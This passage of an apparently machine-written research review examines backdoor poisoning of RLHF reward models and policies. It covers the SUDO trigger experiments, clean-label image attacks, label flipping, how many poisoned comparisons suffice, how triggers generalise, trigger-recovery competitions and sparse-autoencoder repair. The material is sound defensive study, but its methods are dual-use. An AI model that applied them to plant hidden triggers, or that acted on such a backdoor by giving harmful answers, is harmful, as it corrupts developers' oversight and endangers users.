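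For each prompt, the attacker first generates three images. In the strawberry case, one shows strawberries, one is a good picture of some other fruit, and one is a worse picture, also without strawberries. The attacker then makes tiny changes to the good picture. The reward model does not work on pixels directly but on a list of numbers, or features, that an image encoder computes from them. The changes bring the features of the good picture as close as possible to those of the strawberry picture. In symbols, the attacker looks for an image z that solves

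minimise ‖g(z) − g(target)‖², subject to no pixel value differing from the good picture by more than ε,

where g is the encoder. Duan and colleagues start from the good picture, repeatedly move its pixels in the direction that reduces the distance, and cut back any change that exceeds the limit. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the attack on the reward model worked best with a limit of 8, about 3% of the range.

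The attacker submits the altered picture together with the worse one. A person comparing them sees a good picture of fruit and a poor one, and correctly chooses the good one. But the reward model's features for that picture match strawberries. An audit of the labels will not find the attack, because the false information is in the features.

Duan and colleagues added such pairs to a public dataset of 44,900 comparisons at a poisoning rate of 2%. They measured how often the reward model scored a picture with the target concept above one without it. In one reward model, poisoning raised this frequency from 49% to 95% for bald CEOs and from 56% to 100% for strawberries. Across six combinations of trigger and concept and two types of reward model, the frequency after poisoning was always at least 88%. In the strawberry test, the clean-label attack widened the gap in scores more than a version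 in which the attacker controlled the labels.

These tests used only prompts that contained the trigger, so they cannot distinguish a model that rewards strawberries only when the prompt asks for fruit from one that has learned to reward strawberries in any picture. Rewarding strawberries everywhere is the simpler rule and would fit the poisoned comparisons just as well. Only clean comparisons with strawberries under other prompts would count against it.

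The attack also requires the attacker to know which encoder the reward model uses and the developer to leave that encoder unchanged during training. Many reward models for images do use frozen public encoders such as CLIP and BLIP. Duan and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit pictures for annotation, and they did not test whether an AI judge, rather than a person, would choose the altered picture. The method does not carry over easily to text, because a word cannot be changed by 3% as a picture can.

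### Who can use the trigger

Whoever writes the prompt controls whether a prompt-side trigger appears. If the backdoor reaches the policy, a user who knows the secret word can turn off the policy's safety training at will, and other users will probably never type the word. An attacker who chooses an everyday trigger such as "CEO" aims instead to change what ordinary users see. Those users set off the backdoor without knowing it, so the attacker does not have to be present.

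A response-side trigger benefits whoever writes the answers, such as a company whose model competes on a leaderboard or the owner of a web page that a search system ranks. Tong and colleagues added one short token to 10% of the 200,000 passages used to train a reranker, a model that puts retrieved documents in order. The reranker then placed documents with the token first 97% of the time, while a clean reranker did so less than 1% of the time.

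A trigger can also lower a response's score. In another of Tong and colleagues' scenarios, a rival unknowingly builds a model on weights that the attacker has released, and that model puts the trigger in everything it writes. The judge has been trained to give the lowest mark to responses containing the trigger. When the trigger was a rare word and the training items were chosen at random, the share of responses given the lowest mark rose from 64% to 96%.

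An attacker's access often limits where the trigger can go. Rando and Tramèr's annotator cannot write the answers, and so can plant only a prompt-side trigger. Someone who contributes complete comparisons to a public dataset can use either position. The position also affects where a developer could find the trigger. A response-side trigger has to appear in the text it promotes, so a developer who reads the highest-scoring answers may notice it. With a prompt-side trigger, the answers look ordinary for their kind, and the developer would have to find the pattern in the prompts.

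## How many poisoned comparisons are enough

Rando and Tramèr's 2023 experiment is still the most direct evidence on how much poisoned data it takes to backdoor a reward model. They trained a model on about 42,500 comparisons, of which 212 (0.5%) were poisoned, and it ranked most pairs of answers wrongly when the trigger was present. It is less clear whether an attacker poisoning a larger dataset would need about the same number of comparisons or the same percentage.

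### Results from 0.5% to 10%

Rando and Tramèr simulated their attack on the part of the Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged harmlessness, adding "SUDO" to some prompts and swapping the labels on those comparisons. They trained reward models from two LLaMA-2 language models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using a separate reward model for each poisoning rate from 0.5% (212 comparisons) to 10% (4,253). One line of their paper gives the lowest rate as 0.05%, which must be a misprint because 212 is 0.5% of the dataset.

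The table gives each model's accuracy on about 2,200 held-out comparisons, with and without the trigger.

| Poisoning rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
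| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

The first 212 poisoned comparisons caused most of the 7B model's loss of accuracy. At that poisoning rate, completely reversing the model's judgements would have lowered its accuracy by 49 points, from 74.5% to 25.5%. Accuracy actually fell by 32 points, about two thirds of that maximum. Poisoning ten times as many comparisons brought the fall to 95% of the maximum, and then doubling the number added little.

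*Preference Instability in Reward Models* provides a separate check on whether the floor near 27%, about 100 minus the clean accuracy, comes from the model reversing its judgements. It uses the 7B model with 10% poisoning that Rando and Tramèr released. Adding the trigger reversed 92.5% of the judgements that the model had originally got right. If the two studies used the same test comparisons, the judgements that stayed right account for only about 6 of the 27 points of remaining accuracy. The other 21 or so must come from pairs that the model had originally got wrong, so the trigger corrected about five in six of its errors. The model had therefore learned to reverse its own judgements of harmlessness, including the mistaken ones. The 13B model was slightly further from a full reversal at 10% poisoning, with an accuracy of 28.4% when a full reversal would have given about 25%.

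These results do not identify the minimum number of poisoned comparisons needed. Rando and Tramèr tried no rates between 1% and 3% and none below 0.5%, so fewer than 212 comparisons might also have worked. They also report only one model for each combination of size and rate. With 2,200 test comparisons, chance produces a typical error of about one percentage point, and the random order of the training data could add more. This may be why the 7B model hardly changes between 0.5% and 1%, and why the 13B model seems slightly less affected at 4% than at 3%.

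### Choosing the comparisons and the string

An attacker might try to poison fewer comparisons by choosing them carefully. Rando and Tramèr tested this with an attacker they call an oracle, who has a clean reward model and poisons only the comparisons whose two answers differ most in harmfulness according to that model. This approach seems well suited to the Bradley–Terry loss, since a false label has a larger effect when the gap is wide.

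The oracle attacker gained no consistent advantage over random selection. At 0.5% poisoning, the oracle did less damage, leaving the 7B model with 49.1% accuracy when the trigger was present, compared with 42.5% under random selection. At 3% it did more damage, with 29.0% against 38.2%. At the other four rates the two methods were within 1.5 points of each other. One possible reason for the 0.5% result is that the test counted every pair equally, and most pairs are less clear-cut than the ones the oracle chose. A model that had seen reversed labels only on clear-cut pairs might not apply the reversal to less obvious ones. An attack restricted to prompts about murder also performed about as well as random poisoning at most rates.

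Other selection rules might work better. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), which studied ordinary fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, kept the clean data, the trigger, the intended behaviour and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and changed only which examples were poisoned. Success rates ranged from 3% to 80%. An annotator could not easily exploit this, because testing each candidate set requires fine-tuning a model on it. But the range suggests that the success of a randomly chosen set depends partly on luck. Rando and Tramèr trained only one model at each poisoning rate, so their results cannot show how much luck contributed. Any claim that a certain number of poisoned comparisons is enough is therefore true only on average.

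The wording of the trigger made little difference. Besides "SUDO", Rando and Tramèr trained 7B reward models with six other strings:

- a single dollar sign
- the made-up word "chuela2502"
- a jumble of digits and punctuation
- "BeHarmfulNow", which describes the intended behaviour
- five question marks
- a long compound that begins with "SuperGodMode"

Accuracy changed in a similar way for all the triggers, and the one with a relevant meaning had no clear advantage. Dollar signs and question marks are common in ordinary text, but the attack always put them at the very end of the prompt. Few clean prompts presumably end in a stray dollar sign, so the clean data would have contained little evidence against even this trigger.

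### A toy model of the trigger's weight

The main argument for number over share is that clean comparisons lack the trigger and so exert no pull on the weight that the reward model attaches to it. A toy model makes this concrete. Suppose the dataset contains n poisoned comparisons. In each, the answer with the trigger is worse than the other by 1 point, and the attacker has labelled it as preferred. The trigger adds a bonus b to the score, so the attacker's answer leads by b − 1. Without some restraint b would grow forever, so the training objective also includes a penalty of b²/2. Penalising large weights in this way is called regularization. Training then minimises

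−n · log sigmoid(b − 1) + b²/2.

At the minimum the slope is zero, which gives

n · sigmoid(1 − b) = b.

The left side is the combined push from the poisoned comparisons, and the right side is the pull of the penalty. The number of clean comparisons does not appear. Solving the equation gives these values:

| Poisoned comparisons (n) | Bonus (b) | Predicted chance of the attacker's label |
|--|--|--|
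| 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 78% |
| 100 | 4.1 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 99% |

Two poisoned comparisons produce a tie, and a third puts the attacker's answer ahead. After that, each tenfold increase in the number of poisoned comparisons adds only about 2 points to the bonus, because a comparison raises the bonus less once the model already gives its label a high probability. The equation also applies to a prompt-side trigger, where b is the amount by which the trigger reduces the value of harmlessness, and the harmless answer leads by 1 without the trigger.

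This toy model makes the attack look too easy. For n = 212 it gives a bonus of 4.8, which would reverse every pair with a smaller gap, but Rando and Tramèr's 212 comparisons had about two thirds of the possible effect. A real reward model has to learn to recognise the trigger and, if the trigger is in the prompt, to connect it with harmlessness. The toy model starts with a weight reserved for the trigger. It also fixes the quality gap at 1, although more clean data might widen the gap by making a real reward model more confident in its ordinary judgements. A wider gap would raise the number of poisoned comparisons needed, but slowly. The attack reaches a tie at n = 2 when the gap is 1 and at n = 6 when the gap is 3.

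The way the penalty scales is a more serious matter. The toy model adds up the loss over all comparisons and keeps the penalty the same however large the dataset is. Developers usually average the loss instead. If the penalty stays fixed relative to the average, it grows relative to the total as the dataset grows. Suppose 100 poisoned comparisons face a penalty weight of 1, and the developer then makes the dataset 100 times larger by adding clean comparisons. The penalty weight becomes 100, and the equation becomes

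100 · sigmoid(1 − b) = 100 · b.

The solution is b = 0.6, the same as for a single poisoned comparison at the original size, and the attack fails. Under this assumption, only the share of comparisons that are poisoned matters. Real training probably falls between the two cases. Developers often go through preference data only once or a few times, and training may stop long before the penalty balances the push. The number of times the model encounters the trigger then matters most, and that depends on the number of poisoned comparisons, not the number of clean ones.

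Theorists have proved a related result for simple models. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, considered a linear classifier trained on N clean examples and one poisoned example. Each example is a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow with a length and a direction. The attacker picks a random direction for the poisoned example and makes it very long. They proved that the backdoor works, with high probability, if the length r satisfies

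r > ½ · (NτR + √(N²τ²R² + 4/C)).

Here R is the greatest length of any clean example, C sets the weight of the data relative to the penalty, and τ limits how far any clean example points along the attacker's direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. If τ were 0, the formula would reduce to 1/√C, which does not depend on the amount of clean data, as in the toy model. With R and C equal to 1 and 10,000 clean examples, increasing τ from 0 to 0.1 raises the required length from 1 to about 1,000. The formula describes the worst case, and much shorter poisoned examples succeeded in Peinemann and colleagues' experiments on standard datasets.

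The theorem shows that clean data weaken a backdoor only to the extent that they overlap with the trigger. It does not mean that one comparison could corrupt a real reward model, because an annotator cannot write a comparison a thousand times "longer" than the others.

### Flipped labels without a trigger

When an attack has no trigger, clean comparisons do counteract the poisoned ones. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, studied an attacker who can only flip labels and wants the reward model to overrate or underrate one target, such as a certain response. They chose difficult targets, trying to promote the response that a clean reward model scored lowest or demote the one it scored highest.

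The simplest method ranks the comparisons by how similar one of the answers is to the target response. To promote the target, the attacker flips the labels of the comparisons whose rejected answers most resemble it. Similarity can be measured by the scores a clean reward model gives or by internal representations. This method needs no optimisation, and in several domains it matched or beat a more elaborate one based on gradients.

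Wu and colleagues tested label flipping on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a public dataset of about 30,000 comparisons with harmlessness labels, using a reward model built on LLaMA-7B. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90 comparisons, was enough for a 100% success rate at both promoting and demoting target responses. Accuracy on other comparisons hardly changed. Wu and colleagues ran this experiment only once because of its cost. Three defences had no significant effect on the attack, including one that discards the comparisons with the highest loss and retrains the model. In a further test, a policy trained on a reward model with 1% of its labels flipped gave the target response 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% without the attack.

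The same methods were much weaker elsewhere. These are the results of their best promotion attack in other domains, mostly averaged over five runs:

| Domain | Labels flipped | Success rate |
|--|--|--|
| Simulated robot, Hopper | 5% | over 60% |
| Simulated robot, Hopper | 10% | about 90% |
| Simulated robots, Reacher and Walker | 10% | just over 50% |
| Atari video games | 5% | nearly 50% |
| Amazon product reviews | 1% | 60–70% |
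| Amazon product reviews | 5% | 100% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the extreme result for the language model to its dataset, which covers such a limited range of prompts and responses that many comparisons contain identical or nearly identical answers. An attacker can therefore control most of what the reward model learns about a target answer by flipping the comparisons that involve close copies of it. Suppose 100 comparisons concern copies of one answer and the attacker flips 90 of them. The flipped labels then outnumber the honest ones nine to one, even though the attacker has changed only 0.3% of the dataset.

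The success of such an attack depends on the attacker's share of the comparisons about similar content. Adding honest comparisons about the same answers would help protect the target, but adding comparisons on other subjects would only lower the overall poisoning rate. An attacker with a rare trigger supplies all of the relevant comparisons, because no honest annotator uses the trigger. This may explain why a single number is such a poor summary of how much poison is needed. The 0.3% figure also assumes that the attacker can search the whole dataset for the best comparisons to flip, but an annotator can mislabel only the ones they receive. In the robot and Atari tasks, the attack's success declined fairly slowly when the attacker could see only part of the data.

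### Separating number from share

Souly and colleagues varied the number and the share of poisoned examples separately, though in language models rather than reward models. They pre-trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that grew in proportion to model size, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a more than twentyfold difference.

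Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to reward-model training, which also starts from an existing language model. In one, they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a question contained the trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers. At all three sizes, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They found the same pattern when they trained a Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger, but the clean data they added there was mainly harmless instructions, which had little to do with that behaviour. The German experiment is more informative for preference data, because its clean and poisoned examples were questions of the same kind.

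The number of poisoned examples needed was not quite constant in fine-tuning. The formula Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama results implies that growing a dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number by three or four, though they caution that other formulas would fit about as well. Training settings, such as the learning rate (which controls how far each update moves the model), had a larger effect. With 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 poisoned ones to pass 80% at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest.

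*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found, across 161 fine-tuning runs, that whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, although none of its backdoors took hold with fewer than 750. The required number therefore varies widely between behaviours, even if it varies little with the amount of clean data.

Poisoned examples may stop working if they are spread too thinly through the training data. Models learn from batches, small groups of examples that each produce one update. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that extra clean data began to weaken a backdoor once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. Souly and colleagues found that packing many poisoned examples into each batch was wasteful, and suggest that the model needs a certain number of updates that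 include the trigger. With batches of 64, about a quarter of the batches in a dataset the size of Rando and Tramèr's would contain one of the 212 poisoned comparisons. In a dataset of 10 million, about one batch in 700 would. Nobody knows whether a reward model would learn the trigger from poisoned comparisons that far apart.

### When clean data help the attacker

Clarke and colleagues found that, up to that limit, clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In their simplest experiment, they trained a small image classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled pictures of other digits. When the patch was present on those other digits, the classifier labelled them as 7 only 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch raised that rate to 60.5%. Adding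 the same number of correctly labelled pictures of the other digits instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%.

Their explanation is that a classifier trained only on the poisoned pictures could connect "7" with either the patch or the shapes of the digits 0 to 4. Clean pictures of the same digits rule out the shapes, which leaves the patch. The toy model above omits this effect because it gives the poisoned labels only one possible explanation.

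Clarke and colleagues express the idea in a regression model of their own. The strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q·m)),

where n is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones apart from the trigger. The constants a and c represent the penalty, which does not grow with the dataset. With 5,000 poisoned examples and the values that they chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the strength is 3% without clean data. It rises to 63% with 5,000 similar clean examples and 76% with 100,000. It can never exceed 77%, because the second term depends only on the number of poisoned examples.

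A reward model's training data can be ambiguous in a similar way. If every comparison were poisoned, the model could learn to score harmful answers higher with or without the trigger. Clean comparisons about harmlessness contradict that rule and leave the trigger as the best explanation for the reversed labels. Even at the highest poisoning rate that Rando and Tramèr tested, clean comparisons outnumbered poisoned ones by nine to one, so the attack probably already had most of this benefit. If so, adding more clean comparisons would neither help nor hurt the attack much.

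### The missing test for reward models

All these tests of whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters more used models that write text or classify images. No published study seems to have held the number of poisoned comparisons fixed while changing the size of a reward model's dataset. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of attacks after pre-training, including Rando and Tramèr's and the preference-poisoning benchmark PoisonBench, did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

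The experiment would take little compute because it could use a smaller dataset. A researcher could keep the 212 poisoned comparisons and cut the clean ones to about 4,000, which would raise the poisoning rate to 5%. The 7B model's accuracy with the trigger should stay near 42% if only the number of poisoned comparisons matters. If only their share matters, accuracy should fall to about 28%, as it did when Rando and Tramèr poisoned 5% of the full dataset. The smaller dataset would probably lower clean accuracy too, so the researcher would have to compare each result with the floor for that model.

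Until someone runs such a test, the fine-tuning results make the number of poisoned comparisons the better guess for what determines whether a rare trigger works. That guess is less reliable if the dataset is hundreds of times larger than any in these experiments, or if the developer regularizes heavily.

Whether an attack depends on the share of comparisons poisoned or on their number affects how much protection a developer gets from hiring more annotators. Suppose 200 people each label an equal part of 42,500 comparisons, which is about 212 each, or 0.5%. One dishonest annotator could then carry out Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack on the reward model, and ten could poison the 5% they needed to affect the policy. Now suppose the developer hires 2,000 people who also label about 212 comparisons each. If the share matters, one dishonest annotator controls only 0.05% of the data and would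 need nine accomplices to attack the reward model. If the number matters, one is still enough, and a larger workforce is more likely to include one. If one person in 10,000 were willing to do it, the chance of hiring at least one would rise from 2% to 18%.

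## What the trigger feature responds to, and when it fires by mistake

An attacker who supplies enough poisoned comparisons may still not control what the reward model learns from them. In Rando and Tramèr's main experiments, every poisoned prompt ended in "SUDO". A model could fit the poisoned labels equally well by responding to that word, to any word in capitals, or to any stray word after the last sentence. These three rules would give different results on new text.

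Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the exact trigger works on prompts and topics that the attacker never poisoned, whether variants of the trigger work, and whether unrelated text sets off the backdoor. For reward models, there is good evidence only on the first question. Most tests of variants and unrelated text used policies.

### From one topic to all topics

Rando and Tramèr also ran what they call a narrow attack, in which they added the trigger only to conversations about one harmful topic, such as murder, and swapped their labels. The table compares the 7B reward model's accuracy when the trigger is present after this attack and after random poisoning.

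| Poisoning rate | Random prompts poisoned | One topic poisoned |
|--|--|--|
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 54.4% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 36.3% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 30.2% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 28.2% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 29.2% |

Low accuracy in the right-hand column is informative because the test prompts, unlike the poisoned ones, were not all about murder. Rando and Tramèr used the same test set as for random poisoning, and the random test prompts they print include one about framing a mayor and one about isolating an ethnic group.

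A rough calculation confirms that the effect spread beyond prompts about murder. At 3% poisoning, the model's accuracy was 73.7% without the trigger and 30.2% with it. If the trigger had completely reversed the model's judgements about murder and changed nothing else, 92% of the test prompts would have to be about murder to produce that drop. At 0.5% poisoning, where the effect was weak, the share would still have to be 41%.

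The table does not establish that narrow poisoning works better than random poisoning. Narrow poisoning did worse at the lowest rate and slightly worse at the highest, and each figure comes from a single trained model.

The formula for a prompt-side trigger suggests why the effect spreads. Let M be 1 if the prompt is about murder and 0 otherwise, and leave out terms that cancel between the two answers:

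r(x, y) = (w + c·T + d·T·M) · h(y).

Let w be the ordinary value of harmlessness, c the change the trigger makes to it on every topic, and d the further change it makes only on murder. Every poisoned comparison contains the trigger and concerns murder, so the loss depends on c and d only through their sum. Suppose w = 2 and training pushes c + d to −4. The backdoor works only on murder if the whole change goes into d, and on every topic if it goes into c. A penalty on large weights would favour an even split, in which case the trigger would erase the lead of 2 that harmless answers have on other topics and leave a tie. The nearly complete reversal in the real model suggests that most of the change went into c. To confine the backdoor to murder, an attacker would have to add honestly labelled comparisons in which the trigger appears with other topics.

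In the policy, by contrast, Rando and Tramèr found that a narrow backdoor had only limited effect outside its topic.

The trigger also affects questions that have nothing to do with harm. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* added "SUDO" to factual questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark and scored the answers with the public reward model that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned at a 10% rate. Each pair contained the benchmark's best answer and a worse one written by a Llama model. In one example, about which US state produces the most peaches, the reward model preferred "California" without the trigger and "Georgia" with it.

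The study's main results include only pairs that the trigger reversed, so they cannot show how common such reversals are, but an appendix does. Without the trigger, the model ranked the better answer first in 63.6% of the factual pairs, and the trigger reversed 96.9% of those correct rankings. For comparison, the researchers appended a warning to the better answer and a reassurance to the worse one. With up to five attempts per pair, this reversed only 23.9% of the correct rankings.

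All the poisoned comparisons were about harmlessness, so the model must have learned something broader than a preference for harmful answers. It may have learned to reverse its score differences in general. Or a model trained only on harmlessness may judge factual answers by how cautious they sound, and the trigger may reverse that judgment. The study did not test the trigger on unpoisoned reward models, but an ordinary reaction to an odd word is unlikely to explain the gap between 97% and 24%.

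### Paraphrases and unseen years

The best-documented tests of trigger variants come from Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*. They trained policies on the poisoned comparisons, mostly with DPO, without training a reward model. A separate, unpoisoned reward model graded the answers.

In one attack, they appended "What do you think?" to 5% of the prompts in the UltraFeedback dataset and marked the less helpful answer to each as preferred. They then tested the trained policies with the original question and with six paraphrases that were not in the poisoned data. The table shows how many points lower the policies scored on helpfulness than a clean policy for each question.

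| Question at the end of the prompt | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
|--|--|--|
| What do you think? (planted) | 48.0 | 50.2 |
| What are your thoughts? | 19.2 | 29.2 |
| What's your opinion on this? | 14.3 | 23.5 |
| What's your take on the matter? | 7.5 | 10.2 |
| Can you share your perspective? | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| How would you interpret this? | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| How do you see it? | 2.4 | 6.5 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that paraphrases still work to some degree, which is true of the strongest ones. All six mean roughly the same thing, but their effects differ severalfold. The three that begin with "What", as the planted question does, had the largest effects in both policies. Shared wording therefore seems to matter at least as much as shared meaning, although six paraphrases are too few to be sure. The smallest effects may not involve the backdoor. An extra question at the end of a prompt can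 make any model's answer less direct, and the table has no results for a clean policy given the same paraphrases.

Triggers that belong to an ordered series generalize much more broadly. Fu and colleagues put a line stating the current year in every training prompt. The poisoned 3% of comparisons gave the year as 2024 or 2025, and the clean ones gave it as 2022 or 2023. The Llama policy's helpfulness stayed at about 63 points with any year from 2020 to 2023. It fell to about 27 with the two poisoned years, and to 28 and 32 with 2026 and 2027, which no training prompt had given as the current year. The Qwen policy's helpfulness fell to between 18 and 19 for every year from 2024 to 2027.

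The policies had evidently learned a boundary between 2023 and 2024 rather than two particular numbers. The clean comparisons helped set that boundary because they contained the same line with a harmless year. Version numbers gave a similar result with Qwen, but with Llama the effect weakened from 13 points at version 1.1 to 7 at version 1.4.

The choice of string also mattered more in these policies than in Rando and Tramèr's reward models, where every string worked. In another attack, Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the Anthropic data so that the trigger would make the policy mention Tesla. With "SUDO" as the trigger, mentions rose by 97 percentage points in Llama and 99 in Qwen, but with "please" they rose by only 7 and 3. Ordinary users presumably write "please" so often that the clean comparisons contradict the poisoned ones. But "think", another common word, raised mentions by 57 and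 88 points, so word frequency can't fully explain the difference.

### Anger as a trigger

Dutta and colleagues wanted variants of their trigger, an angry remark, to work, and their results show that an attacker can broaden a trigger by training on many different examples of it. At 10% poisoning, their 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained on 2,000 different remarks had an 86% success rate with new angry remarks, almost the same as with remarks from the training data. The rate was 87% with new remarks about topics that the training remarks had not covered. A policy poisoned with a single remark succeeded 83% of the time with that remark but only 66% of the time with new ones.

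Fear worked much the same way. With a smaller Llama policy, the success rate was 80% both for fearful remarks from the training data and for new ones. The trigger could also come late in a conversation. Dutta and colleagues sent violent requests without a trigger and, when the policy refused, followed up with an angry remark. Within three attempts, the policy gave a harmful answer 75% of the time. They do not compare this with three calm follow-ups, so persistence alone may account for some of the harmful answers.

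Dutta and colleagues trained reward models on the poisoned comparisons for a smaller set of experiments with PPO, but they report only what the resulting policies wrote. New angry remarks succeeded 75% of the time in one of these policies, compared with 49% in a policy poisoned with "SUDO". There is no measurement of whether the reward model itself gave higher scores to harmful answers after any angry remark.

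The 8-billion-parameter policy poisoned with "SUDO" gave harmful answers to 87% of violent requests that contained the word, but also to 51% of those that contained an angry remark instead. The angry remark has nothing in common with "SUDO", so this could be false activation on a large scale. Alternatively, the policy may often comply with violent requests whatever follows them.

The 51% has to be compared with how often the policy complied with violent requests that had no trigger. Dutta and colleagues' measure of unintended harm does not isolate that rate, because it combines 50 violent requests without a trigger, 100 ordinary requests without one and 50 ordinary requests with one. The policy answered 28% of these 200 prompts harmfully, or about 56. Only 50 of the prompts were violent, so at least six of the harmful answers were to ordinary requests.

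### Strings recovered by competitors

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition in which participants tried to find planted triggers without seeing the poisoned data. The organisers trained five LLaMA-2 policies with RLHF, each with a different trigger, and poisoned 25% of the comparisons to make the backdoors strong. For each policy, participants submitted a string of 5 to 15 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads). The organisers added the string to every test prompt and scored the policy's answers with a clean reward model, where lower scores meant more harmful answers.

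Twelve teams made valid submissions. The average scores, summed over the five policies, were 12.0 with no string and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best team reached −33.4 and the runner-up −29.7.

The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, recovered the planted trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. The clearest published near miss was Mitka's submission for another policy, "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which lacked only the trigger's final exclamation mark. The policy's average score was −7.3 with this string and −7.5 with the full trigger, so the missing character removed about 2% of the effect. The policy therefore did not need an exact match.

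The winning team found a string for the "ILoveAppleJuice" policy that shared no token with the trigger and worked better, scoring −7.1 against the trigger's −5.2. The string may not have activated the backdoor, because the team had searched for tokens that made the policy's usual refusal less likely, and such a search can produce an ordinary jailbreak.

Both leading teams used an advantage that a real defender would rarely have. The five policies came from the same base model, so the teams could look for tokens whose vector representations differed most between policies. For four of the policies, this cut the winning team's list of candidates from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. In the global warming policy, the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and Mitka guessed the rest of the trigger. The organisers had also revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that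 some were readable English.

### Random strings

As a baseline, the competition's organisers also tried five random strings on each policy. These are the average scores on a set of validation prompts, with the share of the planted trigger's effect that the random strings produced:

| Policy | No string | Random strings | Planted trigger | Share of effect |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 2.78 | −0.50 | −12.09 | 22% |
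| 2 | 2.56 | 2.38 | −6.12 | 2% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.59 | −5.62 | 19% |
| 4 | 3.33 | 0.80 | −5.11 | 30% |
| 5 | 1.88 | 0.93 | −7.44 | 10% |

Unrelated text clearly made the answers worse, but by very different amounts. The averages do not show whether all five random strings had a small effect or one of them set off the backdoor. They also do not show how much random text would have harmed a clean policy's answers.

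In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe a wider search. They backdoored language models by supervised fine-tuning, a cruder method than RLHF, and then added each of 12,000 random tokens to harmful prompts. The planted trigger usually ranked near the top, but many other tokens also made the models comply. In one Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. An automated search for effective strings found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger.

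They conclude that the poisoning made the models easier to jailbreak in general. This complicates any test of false activation in a policy, because a random token can cause a harmful answer either by activating the backdoor or by disrupting a refusal that was already fragile. A reward model doesn't produce refusals, so a tester can compare its scores for the same two answers with and without the extra token.

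A backdoor can also change a policy's responses to prompts with no odd text in them. Most of Fu and colleagues' policies changed by less than 2 percentage points when the trigger was absent, but a 13-billion-parameter Llama policy was an exception. It mentioned Starbucks 25 points more often than a clean policy did with the trigger, and its rate still differed from the clean policy's by 16 points without it. The policy had apparently learned to mention Starbucks but only partly learned to limit this to prompts with the trigger.

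### Sparse features inside a reward model

Looking inside a reward model might reveal what its backdoor responds to. At each layer, the model represents a token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Individual numbers are hard to interpret, because one number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts and one concept is spread over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that converts the activations h into a longer list of features z and then rebuilds the activations from the features:

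z = ReLU(A·h + a), rebuilt h = B·z + b.

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the matrices A and B and the offsets a and b to minimise

‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ · (sum of the features).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises every active feature, so the network learns to represent each token with a few features and leave the rest at zero. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one recognisable property of the text.

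*Preference Instability in Reward Models* trained autoencoders of a closely related type, with 16,384 features, on the activations of four reward models. The researchers averaged each answer's features over its tokens, then took the difference between the two answers in each pair. A classifier used these differences to tell pairs that the trigger had reversed from the same pairs without the trigger. With sparse features instead of raw activations, the same kind of classifier improved from 54.3% to 92.7% accuracy on the Anthropic data, and from 88.7% to 99.3% on the factual questions.

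The gap on the Anthropic data may overstate the advantage of sparse features. Another baseline, which used a compressed version of the raw activations, scored only 34.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. One possible cause is the random split into training and test data. If a pair with the trigger landed in one set and its twin without the trigger in the other, a classifier that memorised pairs would mislabel the twin. This would lower the scores for raw activations even if they contained the information.

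The researchers also used the features to repair the model's judgements. They measured how much each feature's average activation rose when the trigger was present, chose the 200 with the largest rise, and reduced them almost to zero before the model computed its score. This restored 95.1% of the reversed preferences on the Anthropic data and 95.5% on the factual questions. Suppressing 200 random features restored only 14.1% on the Anthropic data, and a similar correction to the raw activations restored 0.8%. The reversal therefore depends heavily on a small, identifiable set of features, about 1% of the total.

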